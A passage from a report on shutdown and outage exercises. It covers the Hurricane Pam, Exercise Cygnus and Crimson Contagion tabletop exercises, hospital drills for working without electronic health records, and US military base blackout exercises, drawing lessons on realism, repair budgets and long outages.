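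These findings support using cheap exercises to train people. A clerk who has to issue vouchers by hand during a shutdown needs the real forms, a queue and some difficult customers, but the ticket machines can be cardboard. Hospitals can teach staff to use paper by simulating the loss of electronic records. The evidence is weaker for organisations, since most of the studies tested individuals or small teams on clinical skills, and none involved dozens of agencies trying to agree on an order.

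The research includes little on finding unknown faults, the other purpose of a shutdown exercise. To build a simple simulator that works, a designer has to know which features of the task matter. When the purpose is to find unknown faults, the designer can't know this, and a feature left out to save money may be the one that fails.

An organisation with a limited budget can save on realism where it understands the system well and mainly needs practice. It should spend the money on the parts it understands poorly, which are usually the stop and the restart. Sending the practice order through the phones and inboxes that staff would use in a real shutdown adds realism at almost no cost. In TOPOFF 2, using real phones exposed a fault that was not in the script.

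## Pandemic and hurricane exercises whose warnings were not acted on

Fixing the faults an exercise finds takes money and staff time that other work also needs. Three government exercises left enough records to trace what happened to their findings before a real disaster. The Hurricane Pam exercise took place 13 months before Hurricane Katrina, Exercise Cygnus about three years before Covid-19, and Crimson Contagion about five months before it. All three were tabletop or simulated exercises. Governments acted on some of the findings but not on many others.

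### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In September 1998, Hurricane Georges turned away from New Orleans at the last moment. Louisiana's emergency planners worked out what would have happened if it hadn't, and in August 2000 they asked FEMA for money to write a response plan, but FEMA did not respond at the time. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on Katrina, describes nearly five years of delays caused by budget problems, arguments over the scope of the work and the reassignment of FEMA staff to homeland security.

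The money arrived in 2004, and FEMA gave its contractor, Innovative Emergency Management (IEM), 53 days to mount the exercise, according to *A Failure of Initiative*, the House Select Committee's report on Katrina. Planners normally write a plan and then test it, but they had no time for that, so they used the exercise to write the plan.

More than 300 officials from federal and state agencies, voluntary groups and 13 parishes (Louisiana's counties) met from 16 to 23 July 2004. The exercise was closest to a tabletop, with groups working out responses as the scenario unfolded. In the scenario, a slow Category 3 hurricane flooded the whole city, 300,000 people did not leave beforehand, and more than 60,000 died. IEM's contract was for more than $500,000, and by August 2005 FEMA had committed over $1.5 million to the project.

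The most important problem left unfixed was the lack of buses and drivers. Officials already knew that about 100,000 residents had no transport of their own. At a follow-up workshop in July 2005, participants reported that they had finished planning how to distribute supplies but had done less than 10% of the transport planning. The city's emergency chief told them he had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. The group then wrote a timeline calling for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be in place 50 hours before a hurricane struck. No level of government arranged them. IEM sent FEMA the draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina.

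The mayor of New Orleans ordered a mandatory evacuation 19 hours before the storm was expected to arrive. City buses picked up people without cars but took them only as far as the Superdome, a stadium inside the city. At least one nursing home could not find drivers to move its patients. The House Select Committee found that more than 70,000 people were still in the city after the storm.

Officials and rescuers made more use of Pam's other findings. State transport officials used the exercise to improve their contraflow plan, in which traffic leaves the city on both sides of the motorway, and more than 1.2 million people left in the 48 hours before the storm. Rescue crews also followed a plan from the workshops, carrying people from flooded houses to dry ground, where other teams were supposed to collect them for medical checks. But there were often no buses to take people onward, so some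 waited there for days without food or water.

### Exercise Cygnus and Covid-19

Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, ran Exercise Cygnus for the Department of Health from 18 to 20 October 2016. It was a simulated exercise, officially called a command-post exercise. More than 950 people took part, mostly from their usual workplaces, and communicated by phone and email. Ministers attended simulated meetings of COBR, the government's emergency committee. The scenario was set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that could infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. A vaccine was on order but not yet available.

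Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) concluded that the country's command structures were sound but that its plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It listed 22 lessons. Several concerned faults that would have mattered in almost any pandemic:

- The NHS proposed to free hospital beds by moving patients into social care. Local responders doubted that social care could support them.
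- There was no overview of the country's pandemic plans. Some plans named in the national strategy no longer existed, and some arrangements survived only in the memories of staff who had worked on the 2009 swine flu outbreak.
- Departments needed Parliament to relax a large number of legal restrictions, and could have drafted the legislation in advance.
- Public Health England's emergency managers could support every local group that took part, because only eight areas did. In a real pandemic every area would need them at once.

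The last item is a failure that would occur only at full scale, so it did not happen in the exercise. The organisers spotted it by counting their staff when somebody asked what would change if the whole country were affected. That question can be asked in any format at no extra cost.

The government did act on some of the Cygnus findings. East Devon Watch's *What was Exercise Cygnus and what did it find?* (2020), a copy of a newspaper explainer, traces some of the emergency legislation used against Covid-19 to the Cygnus recommendations and adds that a government spokesperson pointed to extra planning for excess deaths. Public Health England also ran Exercise Pica, a follow-up on pandemic flu for general practice and other primary care, and cited Cygnus in its report (Public Health England, 2018). There is much less evidence of action on social care. Care executives told the Guardian they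 were unaware of any request to help work out how many patients care homes could take. In the spring of 2020, hospitals in England discharged thousands of patients into care homes to free beds.

### Crimson Contagion and Covid-19

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion as a series of increasingly realistic exercises. City of Chicago (2019) lists an internal tabletop in January 2019, another for Chicago and Illinois in April, a federal seminar in May and a functional exercise from 13 to 16 August. According to IEM's *Pandemic Data for HHS’s Crimson Contagion Exercise*, the August exercise was the most extensive functional exercise HHS had ever held, and 12 states took part. IEM, which had run Hurricane Pam, supplied invented case data for players to analyse.

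The scenario was a pandemic of H7N9 influenza that began in China. *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, a New York Times story republished by Pulse Uganda, puts the scenario's toll at 110 million Americans ill and 586,000 dead. It describes agencies competing over who was in charge, and states and hospitals struggling to find out what equipment was available.

HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings* (2020), a draft marked "do not distribute", traces part of that confusion to two federal plans, neither of which described how the government should organise itself when HHS was in charge. The draft also warned that the government had not set aside enough money for a severe influenza pandemic, and that it was unclear whether states could redirect existing federal grants. Leadership did prove unstable when Covid-19 arrived, with the White House moving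 it from the health secretary to the vice president in February 2020 and FEMA taking over the federal operation in March.

HuffPost, summarising the Times, reported that the administration took little action on many of the lessons. But HHS had much less time than the British government. HHS finished its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) in January 2020, when the virus was already spreading. In five months it could have decided who was in charge, but it could hardly have got Congress to create a new fund.

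### Where the findings stopped

Often nobody had clearly taken responsibility for the next step. Hurricane Pam produced a draft plan, but people who had worked on it disagreed about what it was. Some parish and state officials regarded it as a contract. The emergency director of Jefferson Parish expected FEMA's trucks two or three days after a storm, and told the House Select Committee that substantial help took 11 days to arrive. IEM's president called the plan a "bridging document" that state and local officials were supposed to turn into detailed plans. A FEMA official listed six subjects the state should have developed and thought the state had made progress on only one. A morning's tabletop on the draft plan, with a facilitator asking who would do each task, could have revealed this disagreement. Public Health England was even less specific after Cygnus, suggesting only that "the appropriate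 organisations" review the lessons and decide whether any further action was needed.

Lack of money also delayed work on Pam. FEMA postponed a session in September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for participants' travel, about 1% of what it eventually committed to the project. It had money for other parts of the work, since FEMA's *Southeast Louisiana Catastrophic Hurricane Plan* (2004), an order from the same month, paid the contractor $199,969 to complete the plan. A second full exercise, planned for the summer of 2005, never took place, apparently for lack of funds. State officials had already cut six subjects from the first exercise because FEMA thought the original proposal too expensive. One was evacuation before the storm, which they reasoned earlier studies had covered.

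Secrecy meant that fewer people could notice when a fault had not been fixed. Peters reported in *Lloyd* that local government witnesses at the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19 complained that Whitehall had kept the lessons of Cygnus from their sector. Councils arrange social care, but most had not taken part in the exercise, and only those in the eight participating areas knew something about it. The government released the report in 2020, after a freedom-of-information request and a legal challenge that the campaigners at Cygnus Reports describe. HHS marked its drafts on Crimson Contagion as restricted and released the final version in September 2020, also after a request. Officials can reasonably argue that players speak more frankly in private. They can also argue that a list of weaknesses would help an attacker, which is a weak reason for secrecy about influenza exercises but a stronger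 one for shutdown exercises. Organisers of shutdown exercises may have to share findings with everyone who must act on them without publishing every detail.

Other crises took staff away from planning. The attacks of 11 September 2001 delayed the first contract on the New Orleans plan, and Ebola forced British planners to postpone Cygnus, which had been planned for 2014. But a crisis can also build support for planning. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, FEMA's head of response told its director that a hurricane in New Orleans might kill more people than the tsunami had, and the director then backed the planning work.

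### Did the exercises predict the disasters?

Tom Davis, who chaired the House Select Committee, called Pam "so very prescient". Pam did resemble Katrina, but the organisers had built the flood into the exercise. Emergency managers had worried about such a flood for years, so scientists at Louisiana State University designed a storm that would fill the city with water. The players discovered other problems, such as the shortage of drivers.

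Pam was not a very good forecast. It assumed that 300,000 people would stay and more than 60,000 would die, but more than 70,000 stayed and fewer than 2,000 died. Better evacuation explains some of the difference, which is to the exercise's credit, but its scenario was still a worst case and not an estimate.

Cygnus and Crimson Contagion rehearsed an influenza pandemic, not a coronavirus one. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) rejected the claim that Covid-19 was an unforeseeable "black swan". Two other coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had already caused outbreaks, and the inquiry called the lack of a coronavirus pandemic scenario in the official risk assessments "a fundamental error". A former head of the government's emergency planning unit told the inquiry that planning for several kinds of pandemic would have needed more staff than the unit had. Shutdown planners have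 the same problem, since an organisation that always rehearses a cyberattack may learn whether its phone lists work but little about how to handle a shutdown forced by a faulty software update.

There is also a selection effect, because governments hold many exercises and journalists go back to the few that resemble a later disaster. Pam was the first of 25 disaster scenarios that FEMA had chosen for this kind of planning, and neither of the attacks simulated in TOPOFF 2 ever happened. A fair test of whether exercises predict disasters would start from a complete list of exercises over ten or twenty years. The value of the three exercises is clear without that test. For example, New Orleans was short of drivers in 2005, and would have been for any hurricane that required an evacuation.

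The organisers of Pam and Cygnus both focused on coping with a disaster already under way. Pam dealt mainly with what to do once the city had flooded, and Cygnus began seven weeks into the pandemic, when players had to cope with mass illness. Both inquiries criticised this focus on consequences. The House Select Committee asked whether a plan that left 300,000 people in a flooded city could be acceptable, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that officials had failed to plan to prevent the illness and deaths in their own worst case. A shutdown exercise that begins with the technology already off similarly leaves out the order to shut it down and the shutdown itself.

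### Exercise Pegasus

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry tried to make exercise findings harder to lose. It called for a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering every stage from the first outbreak to later waves (recommendation reproduced in Scottish Government, 2026). After each exercise, each government should publish its findings within three months and an action plan within six, and a single online archive should hold all the reports, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. In its *Inquiry Recommendations*, the inquiry also asked each government to cut the number of bodies responsible for emergencies and put a single ministerial committee at the centre, which would help to settle who is responsible for acting on a finding.

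The first exercise under this scheme was Pegasus, led by the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC). Every government department and thousands of people took part. According to the ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025), the exercise simulated an outbreak of a new enterovirus from a fictional island, and its three main days were 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The three days covered emergence, containment and mitigation, so Pegasus included the early weeks that Cygnus had skipped. It also made players respond to a disease other than influenza.

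Publication has been slower than the inquiry wanted. Live play ended on 5 November 2025, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025), so a three-month deadline would have fallen in early February 2026. The government instead promised a full report in winter 2026, more than a year after live play. It planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for the summer of 2026, as a minister told the House of Lords in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January 2026* (2026). That is a reason to delay the full report, but not the findings about the first weeks of a pandemic, which don't depend on how recovery goes.

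Some early findings went into a new pandemic strategy, published on 25 March 2026 (ADPH, *Pandemic Preparedness strategy published*, 2026). HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* puts the investment behind it at about £1 billion. National Health Executive lists promises including larger stockpiles of laboratory supplies, better testing and contact tracing, common data standards, and a draft "All Pandemic Hazards Bill" that would give ministers ready-made legal options for different diseases. Nine years earlier, Cygnus had recommended preparing legislation in advance. The money and promises are a clear improvement on what followed Cygnus, but without the full report, people outside government cannot check before winter whether the strategy omits a serious problem that players found.

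### Whether a live failure prompts more repair

People who favour live exercises sometimes argue that an organisation will repair a fault that has hurt it but ignore one that only appeared in a report. This is plausible, since customers complain when a real switch-off stops a service they use, and a simulated failure brings no such pressure.

British pandemic planning gives some support to this view. After Cygnus, Public Health England suggested that the government consider reviewing its 2011 influenza strategy. That strategy was still in force when Covid-19 arrived, and DHSC's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* replaced it only in 2026, after the pandemic and a public inquiry. In Louisiana, a real storm that missed the city prompted the planning.

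Other real events prompted much less. SARS and MERS did not lead British officials to assess the risk of a coronavirus pandemic. Seven years after swine flu, its lessons were fading from institutional memory. Hurricane Georges led to a request for money that was not granted for years. Small scares can even make people less careful. Officials in Mississippi told the House Select Committee that some residents ignored the evacuation order for Katrina partly because they were tired of evacuating. They had been ordered to leave for Hurricane Ivan in 2004 and Hurricane Dennis in 2005, and both storms had come ashore farther east. A live shutdown exercise that goes smoothly because neighbours lent staff and equipment might make managers less careful too.

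None of this evidence comes from live exercises. Covid-19 and Katrina caused far more harm than any exercise organiser would allow, so the repairs that followed are weak evidence of what a four-hour switch-off would lead organisations to fix. A useful comparison would take similarly serious faults, some found on paper and some in a live test, in organisations with similar budgets, and count how many had been fixed a year later. The US military's blackout exercises come closer to this because their failures happened during rehearsals.

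### Paying for the repair

The three exercises give an organisation choosing a format a reason to decide on the repairs before the exercise. If it can afford either an elaborate simulation or a tabletop plus the repairs that follow, the tabletop is usually the better choice. New Orleans learned that it was short of drivers without a more realistic simulated hurricane, but it still needed someone with the authority and the money to hire them.

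It would be sensible for the senior manager who approves the exercise to also set aside a repair budget and agree to a date for a second, shorter exercise. The improvement plan would work as in the American system, except that anyone who decided not to repair a fault would have to sign a statement explaining why. Some faults are too expensive to repair, but people who depend on the technology could at least learn from the statement that the fault is still there.

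The second exercise should repeat the situation that caused trouble in the first. If the night manager could not reach anyone authorised to order a shutdown, the organisers should phone that manager again at night six months later and ask for the order.

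## Partial-live exercises: hospitals working without electronic records

Hospitals regularly switch off the electronic patient records they depend on so that engineers can maintain the software. While engineers install an update, usually at night, doctors and nurses work on paper or from a backup copy. Every planned shutdown is a partial-live exercise, even if staff do not think of it as one. Faults and cyberattacks have also forced hospitals to work without electronic records for anything from an hour to several months, so the rehearsals can be compared with real outages.

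### What stops when the records go down

Hospital staff use an electronic health record (EHR) to look up a patient's history, order drugs and tests, receive results and catch mistakes. A hospital needs a fallback for each of these uses, and each fallback has a weakness.

| What stops | Fallback | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a patient's history | A read-only copy of the records | Contains nothing newer than its last update |
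| Ordering drugs and tests | Paper forms, faxed or carried by runners | Forms go missing or nobody can read them |
| Automatic checks for allergies, doses and drug interactions | A pharmacist or second nurse checks by hand | The checker has to know what the patient already takes |
| Receiving laboratory and scan results | Phone calls and printed reports | The result may not reach the right doctor |
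| Identifying patients | Temporary record numbers | One patient can end up with two records |

The read-only copy of patients' charts matters most, because staff who can see a patient's allergies and current drugs can do much of the other work by hand. *Hospital Preparedness for Unplanned Information Technology Downtime Events* (2018), a planning guide from the Massachusetts General Hospital Center for Disaster Medicine, describes designated computers that save the charts to their own hard drives at set intervals, for example every 15 minutes.

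Staff also have to know which copy to use. A London intensive care unit had an offline chart that any computer on the network could open, and a few backup computers that could print charts if the whole network failed. *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019) describes an eight-hour failure there. The network failed only in some places and the hospital had no general plan, so staff took longer to work out whether the network or the main server was at fault.

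The automatic drug checks are harder to replace. The Joint Commission's *Preserving patient safety after a cyberattack* (2023), an alert from the body that accredits many US hospitals, describes a patient who started taking warfarin, a blood thinner, while the EHR was down. The patient was already taking a drug that strengthens warfarin's effect, but no warning appeared. Laboratory results were also slow, and the patient developed internal bleeding. The hospital's pharmacy then began monitoring high-risk drugs more closely by hand.

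When the EHR comes back after an outage, a drug order placed beforehand may still appear as pending even though a nurse has already given the drug and recorded it on paper. The MGH Center for Disaster Medicine warns that the patient could then receive too much of the drug.

### From one ward to the whole hospital

A first drill can be as small as one ward for one hour:

1. The nurse in charge checks that the read-only computer works and that the paper forms are in place.
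2. At ten o'clock, IT staff lock the ward's EHR accounts. If they only ask people to ignore the screens, the exercise is simulated, and someone in a hurry will probably look something up.
3. A doctor writes a drug order on paper, and a runner takes it to the pharmacy. The pharmacist checks it against the read-only copy.
4. The laboratory phones through a result, and the nurse who answers reads it back.
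5. A safety observer who still has access to the live EHR compares each paper order with it, and steps in if an order could harm the patient.
6. At eleven, IT staff unlock the accounts. The ward types in everything it wrote on paper, and a second person compares the two.

This is enough to find out whether the forms exist, the phone numbers work and the younger staff can fill in a paper drug chart. The MGH Center for Disaster Medicine notes that many hospitals' emergency forms date from before they had electronic records and look nothing like the screens staff know. Staff then have to learn unfamiliar tools just as they lose their usual ones.

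The next step is an unannounced drill that lasts a whole shift and includes the pharmacy and laboratory. According to Becker's ASC Review's *Patient Safety Tool*, four outpatient surgery centres in Florida hold an unannounced drill every year and record it on a one-page form with yes/no questions and space for an action plan. They fill in the same form after a real outage, so it is easy to see whether the drill missed something.

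Planned maintenance lets the whole hospital take part in the exercise with little extra disruption, since the shutdown would happen anyway. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital that turned off its information system from 2:00 to 3:30 in the morning to upgrade its servers and database. The hospital had 1,936 inpatients, 32 emergency patients and four emergency operations under way. Staff looked up records in one emergency program and wrote prescriptions in another. They issued 22 prescriptions for drugs, laboratory tests and other examinations, which took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds each to carry out.

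The upgrade showed that the emergency programs worked, but 22 prescriptions for almost 2,000 inpatients is a very light load. The time of night explains some of this. The hospital had also announced the shutdown, so doctors could write orders before two o'clock or leave them until half past three. The MGH Center for Disaster Medicine warns that staff in a real outage may also be tempted to delay care and "wait out" the problem, which is dangerous when nobody knows how long the outage will last. In a drill with a fixed end, waiting is often sensible, but it makes the fallback look less busy than it would be in a real outage.

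Maintenance also gives few staff any practice. If a hospital always does it on Sunday nights, only the people working then take part, so the day shifts need their own drills.

In an unplanned outage, someone has to decide that the EHR is really down and tell everyone to switch to paper. Planned maintenance doesn't rehearse this either. The MGH Center for Disaster Medicine recommends that a small team assess the problem within ten minutes and that a larger one, of no more than 10 to 15 people, meet by phone soon afterwards. An unannounced page to both teams would test this without taking the EHR offline.

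### What US guidance asks for

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a US federal office, publishes the SAFER guides, a set of eight checklists that hospitals use to assess their own records systems. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025) covers outages. Its recommendations include:

- enough paper forms in each patient care area for at least eight hours
- a read-only copy, ideally updated every hour and tested every week
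- temporary record numbers for new patients, and a way to match them to the EHR afterwards
- a way to alert staff that doesn't use the same computers or network as the EHR, such as a mobile phone call tree
- an unannounced downtime drill at least once a year.

ONC also gives some guidance on shutting systems down, which most disaster planning leaves out. An EHR exchanges data with laboratory, pharmacy and other systems, and data in transit can disappear without warning if staff stop or restart a connection carelessly. ONC advises emptying the queues of waiting data first.

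In its alert on cyberattacks, the Joint Commission tells hospitals to prepare for a much longer outage, with four weeks or more without life-critical and safety-critical technology. A ward would use 84 of ONC's eight-hour stocks of forms in four weeks. It can print more only if someone has arranged a printer that works without the hospital's network.

ONC's guidance does not specify whether a drill has to turn off the real EHR. The Joint Commission suggests drills every year or every quarter, depending on staff turnover and recent experience, and "perhaps even a full-scale exercise to simulate a downtime event". A hospital could follow both documents and still turn off its EHR only for maintenance.

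### Evidence from drills and incident reports

Simulated drills tend to produce good results. *Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise held in July 2024 at a South Korean hospital. Sixty staff sat at workstations in the hospital's computer room and guided seven simulated outpatients through a virtual copy of the building, from registration to payment. All seven completed their visits in 25 to 47 minutes, with no billing errors. The exercise used about 80 hours of staff time by the paper's formula, compared with about 150 for the previous year's conventional training.

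The hospital normally handles about 3,500 outpatient visits a day, so an exercise with seven patients and 60 staff was a weak test of how the fallback would cope with a crowd. The emergency prescription program ran on the internal messaging system, and the scenario assumed that this system and the network would keep working. That might well be false after a cyberattack. The exercise did reveal two faults, in user permissions and in how the program classified prescriptions.

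Bae and colleagues also cite a German simulation in which 20 intensive care nurses looked after actors playing patients while a simulated attack altered the readings on the patients' monitors. Only about 60% noticed that something was wrong with the equipment. A drill that starts with an announcement that the system is down doesn't test whether staff would notice the problem themselves.

Reports from real outages look much worse. Becker's Hospital Review's *5 study insights into patient safety events when EHRs go down* summarises a study that searched 80,381 safety reports and found 76 that explicitly described an event during EHR downtime. Of those, 48.7% involved laboratory orders and results, and 14.5% involved ordering or giving drugs. In 46%, staff had not followed the downtime procedures or the hospital had none.

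These numbers cannot show how often downtime harms patients, because staff don't report everything and outages that went smoothly produce no reports. The reports do suggest placing drill observers along the path from the ward to the laboratory and back, which involves several handovers, because patient identification and communication were common problems. *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime* (Larsen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), which concentrates on the laboratory, judges that most hospitals are not adequately prepared.

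Experience with paper also varies between hospitals. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* covers three Swedish emergency departments that still used a paper sheet daily for vital signs and urgent prescriptions. Their staff had less to learn when the EHR was unavailable than staff who had used only electronic records, so a good result there might not carry over to a fully electronic hospital.

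### What long outages brought

Most outages are short. Bae and colleagues cite a 20-year Dutch study of 39 computer failures that disrupted emergency care, 36 of which ended within hours. Errors in the hospitals' own networks and software caused 85% of them. A drill of an hour or two is a reasonable rehearsal for this kind of failure.

Outages caused by cyberattacks last much longer. According to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, hospitals that switch to downtime procedures because of an attack stay on them for more than 24 days on average, at an average cost of $10 million. John Riggi of the American Hospital Association said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Why hospitals should prepare for a month of downtime after cyberattack* that critical systems often take three to four weeks to restore.

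The University of Vermont Health Network lost access to its electronic health records for almost a month after a cyberattack in late October 2020. Its cancer centre had to turn away chemotherapy patients at first because staff could not see their treatment plans. Ascension, a chain of about 140 US hospitals, discovered an attack on 8 May 2024 and did not finish restoring its records until mid-June. Clinicians there told reporters about lost laboratory results and medication errors.

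Ireland's case is the closest to a deliberate shutdown. The May 2021 attack disabled all clinical and non-clinical systems, according to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*, and the national health service turned off its own computers across the country within hours to stop the attack from spreading. The attackers handed over a decryption key within about a week, but the health service needed about four months to restore all its servers.

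Drills had usually assumed that some of the hospital's other technology would still work. *When all computers shut down*, which draws lessons from an attack on a general hospital, notes that staff lost their email and the contact lists stored on the hospital's systems, so they needed another way to reach everyone, from managers to paramedical staff.

The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 also affected more than the EHR. A faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world, and technicians had to repair each one by hand. For *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly checked from outside whether hospitals' internet services responded. They found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (34%). Of the disruptions they detected by scanning internet addresses, 58% ended within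 six hours and 8% lasted more than 48.

Of the 1,098 services that failed, Tully and colleagues classed 239 as directly relevant to patients, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. Staff schedules and networked printers also failed. A hospital that planned to print charts from the read-only computer would have needed those printers, but a drill that turned off only the EHR would have left them running. The study measured interruptions rather than harm to patients, and it included only hospitals that use one company's EHR. The team could not see whether staff had worked around a failed service, and 631 services were either irrelevant to care or impossible to identify.

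### Failures that take days to appear

Some failures appear only in long outages, so a short drill cannot reproduce them, however many wards take part. One is the backlog of paper records. Suppose a ward makes 600 entries a day and each takes a minute to type into the EHR afterwards. A one-hour drill leaves 25 minutes of typing, but a four-week outage leaves 280 hours, or seven 40-hour weeks for one person, on top of patient care. Staff can scan some of the paper instead, but ONC recommends entering information such as orders as coded data. An allergy recorded only in a scanned note is unlikely to trigger an automatic alert.

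The read-only copy also goes out of date. After an hour it is almost complete. Most hospital patients stay for less than a week, so after ten days it contains nothing about the current illness of most people on the ward. It also has no record of patients who have never been to the hospital before.

Fatigue also builds up. Everything takes longer on paper, and the MGH Center for Disaster Medicine expects the strain on staff to grow once an outage passes a few hours. It recommends arranging rest, food, water and time off the ward. Managers can call in extra people and ask others to stay late for a day but not for a month, so a staffing level that is sufficient in a one-day drill may be too low for a long outage.

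Hospitals bill from their records, so an outage also delays billing. A day's delay is only an inconvenience, but after several weeks a hospital may still be paying wages and suppliers without being able to charge for most of its work. Bae and colleagues note that a 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims, halted payments for thousands of organisations whose own computers were working normally. The Joint Commission recommends including billing forms in the downtime supplies.

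Hospitals can rehearse parts of a long outage. Organisers can start a drill on "day ten" by giving the ward a ten-day-old, read-only copy of its electronic records and a pile of paper charts from earlier shifts. They can ask the billing office to prepare claims from 50 paper records and time the work. One outpatient clinic could also work on paper for a week. This would show some of the real backlog and fatigue, although the clinic's staff would know that the rest of the hospital could help.

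### Making a live drill safe enough

Patients on the ward have not volunteered for the drill, so the hospital has to limit the risk to them before it locks any accounts. The read-only copy of the records must be up to date and working, and the hospital should already have restarted the system successfully on a smaller scale. Extra staff also help. During the drill, an observer needs access to the live EHR and the authority to intervene, and the nurse in charge must be able to end the drill at once if a patient deteriorates or too many patients arrive.

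These precautions make the test easier to pass. An observer who catches a wrong dose protects the patient but also hides what would have happened without her. The hospital can recover some of this information by recording every intervention as a failure of the fallback. It should also include the extra staff in the results, since a ward that needed two more nurses during the exercise would need them throughout a real outage.

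Some work is too risky to include in a drill. The MGH Center for Disaster Medicine lists chemotherapy and weight-based doses for children among the tasks that are especially dangerous without computer support. A careful hospital will keep both on the live EHR, which leaves the fallback untested where a mistake would do the most harm. Pharmacists can practise these tasks on fictional patients. They can also check whether paper copies of the treatment plans exist and are current, which would have been useful in Vermont.

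A partial drill also leaves the rest of the hospital running, so the pharmacy handles paper orders from only one ward, and a patient who needs a complicated scan can go elsewhere. Princeton Community Hospital in West Virginia, which the Joint Commission praises for its response to a cyberattack, switched to paper within an hour but sent emergency cases to other hospitals. Its plan worked partly because those hospitals were open, which might not be the case in a regional outage.

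### AI tools in clinics

Hospitals now also use AI to write notes, read scans and help doctors look for disease, but guidance on working without it is only starting to appear. ONC's revised *SAFER Guides* (2025) added AI to the guide on organisational responsibilities, but none of the 13 recommended practices in the contingency planning guide deals with AI tools.

When some of these tools are unavailable, doctors fall back on their own skill, which may have faded. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found adenomas in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so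 differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop, but the result is worrying because the doctors were experienced.

Paper forms cannot prevent this kind of loss. Hospitals could turn the AI off for a small random share of procedures throughout the year and track how well doctors do without it. This partial-live test would be much safer than an outage because a second doctor could review the recordings. It would also keep the doctors in practice.

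## Full-live exercises: cutting the power to military bases and national grids

Since 2018 the US military has disconnected whole bases from the public electricity supply to test whether they can keep working on their own generators. Officials call these tests Energy Resilience Readiness Exercises or Black Start Exercises. By September 2025, engineers from Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had run them at 33 installations, affecting more than 800,000 people, according to MIT News' *Power-outage exercises strengthen the resilience of US bases*. The Air Force and Army now also run their own.

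Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Army, Navy and Air Force departments to each hold these exercises at five or more installations a year. The requirement was due to expire after 2027, but Congress extended it to 2032 in December 2024. No exercise may last longer than five days.

The law also requires the outside supply to stop before anyone turns on the backup generators, so the generators have to start by themselves, pick up the load and carry it until the outside supply returns.

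### How a blackout exercise runs

Planning takes months and sometimes more than a year. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Black Start Exercise* (2020) lists the documents planners collect, including generator lists, wiring diagrams, maps of the communications network, refuelling plans and utility bills. These documents often contradict one another, so the planners visit the buildings and interview the people who work there. Visiting the generator room is an easy way to find errors in a diagram that everyone in a tabletop exercise would trust.

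The planners then decide who must not lose power. The law lets them exempt housing, shops and recreation buildings. Fort Hood in Texas, which cut its power on 15 March 2022, also exempted its hospital, an airfield it shares with commercial airlines, and a centre hosting a large training exercise. *Experts answer questions about upcoming Fort Hood power outage exercise* (Cruz, 2022) reports that officers had identified families who needed continuous power for health reasons. The garrison commander warned that leaving too much switched on would defeat the purpose of the exercise.

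Exemptions can greatly reduce the area an exercise tests. At Camp Humphreys in South Korea, engineers cut power only to selected facilities in April 2026 and spared family housing, barracks, the main shops and the childcare centre (DVIDS's *No power, no problem*, from the US military's media service). This was a partial-live exercise, although it had the same official name as the others.

On the day of the exercise, the utility or the base's engineers disconnect the supply. DVIDS's *Fort Stewart-Hunter Army Airfield goes dark for Black Start* (2026) describes an exercise in Georgia that began at 8:30 a.m. Generators were running within a minute, and more than 15 evaluators watched how buildings functioned and people responded. Engineers restored power to the hospital, schools and housing in stages during the day. Staff from outside the base observe and keep the process safe, but the base's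 own staff have to solve any problems.

Many exercises combine the real outage with scripted events, such as controllers announcing a cyberattack on the control systems or the loss of a backup power plant. When March Air Reserve Base in California cut its power in July 2026, the planners added the effects of an imaginary 7.4-magnitude earthquake (Sitterding, 2026, *March Conducts an Energy Resilience Readiness Exercise*). Scripted events let a base practise for damage that nobody would cause on purpose, but they can reveal only what a simulated exercise would.

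Afterwards the base receives a report that gives the time of each significant event in each building, traces links between faults and recommends repairs. Army bases also send a corrective action plan to their headquarters, which tracks the repairs. Each exercise cost between $250,000 and $500,000 in 2019, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It is unclear whether that includes costs to residents and units, such as spoiled food and lost working time.

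### How long the power stays off

Lincoln Laboratory's exercises last up to 15 hours, and the Army usually aims for eight. The Air Force's longest, at Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia in March 2025, lasted 24 hours. *Powering Through the Dark* (Broughton, 2025) notes that the extra time let the logistics squadron carry out its plan for refuelling the generators, which rarely happens in these exercises. A generator with a full tank may easily last eight hours, so a shorter outage cannot test whether the fuel trucks would reach every building in time.

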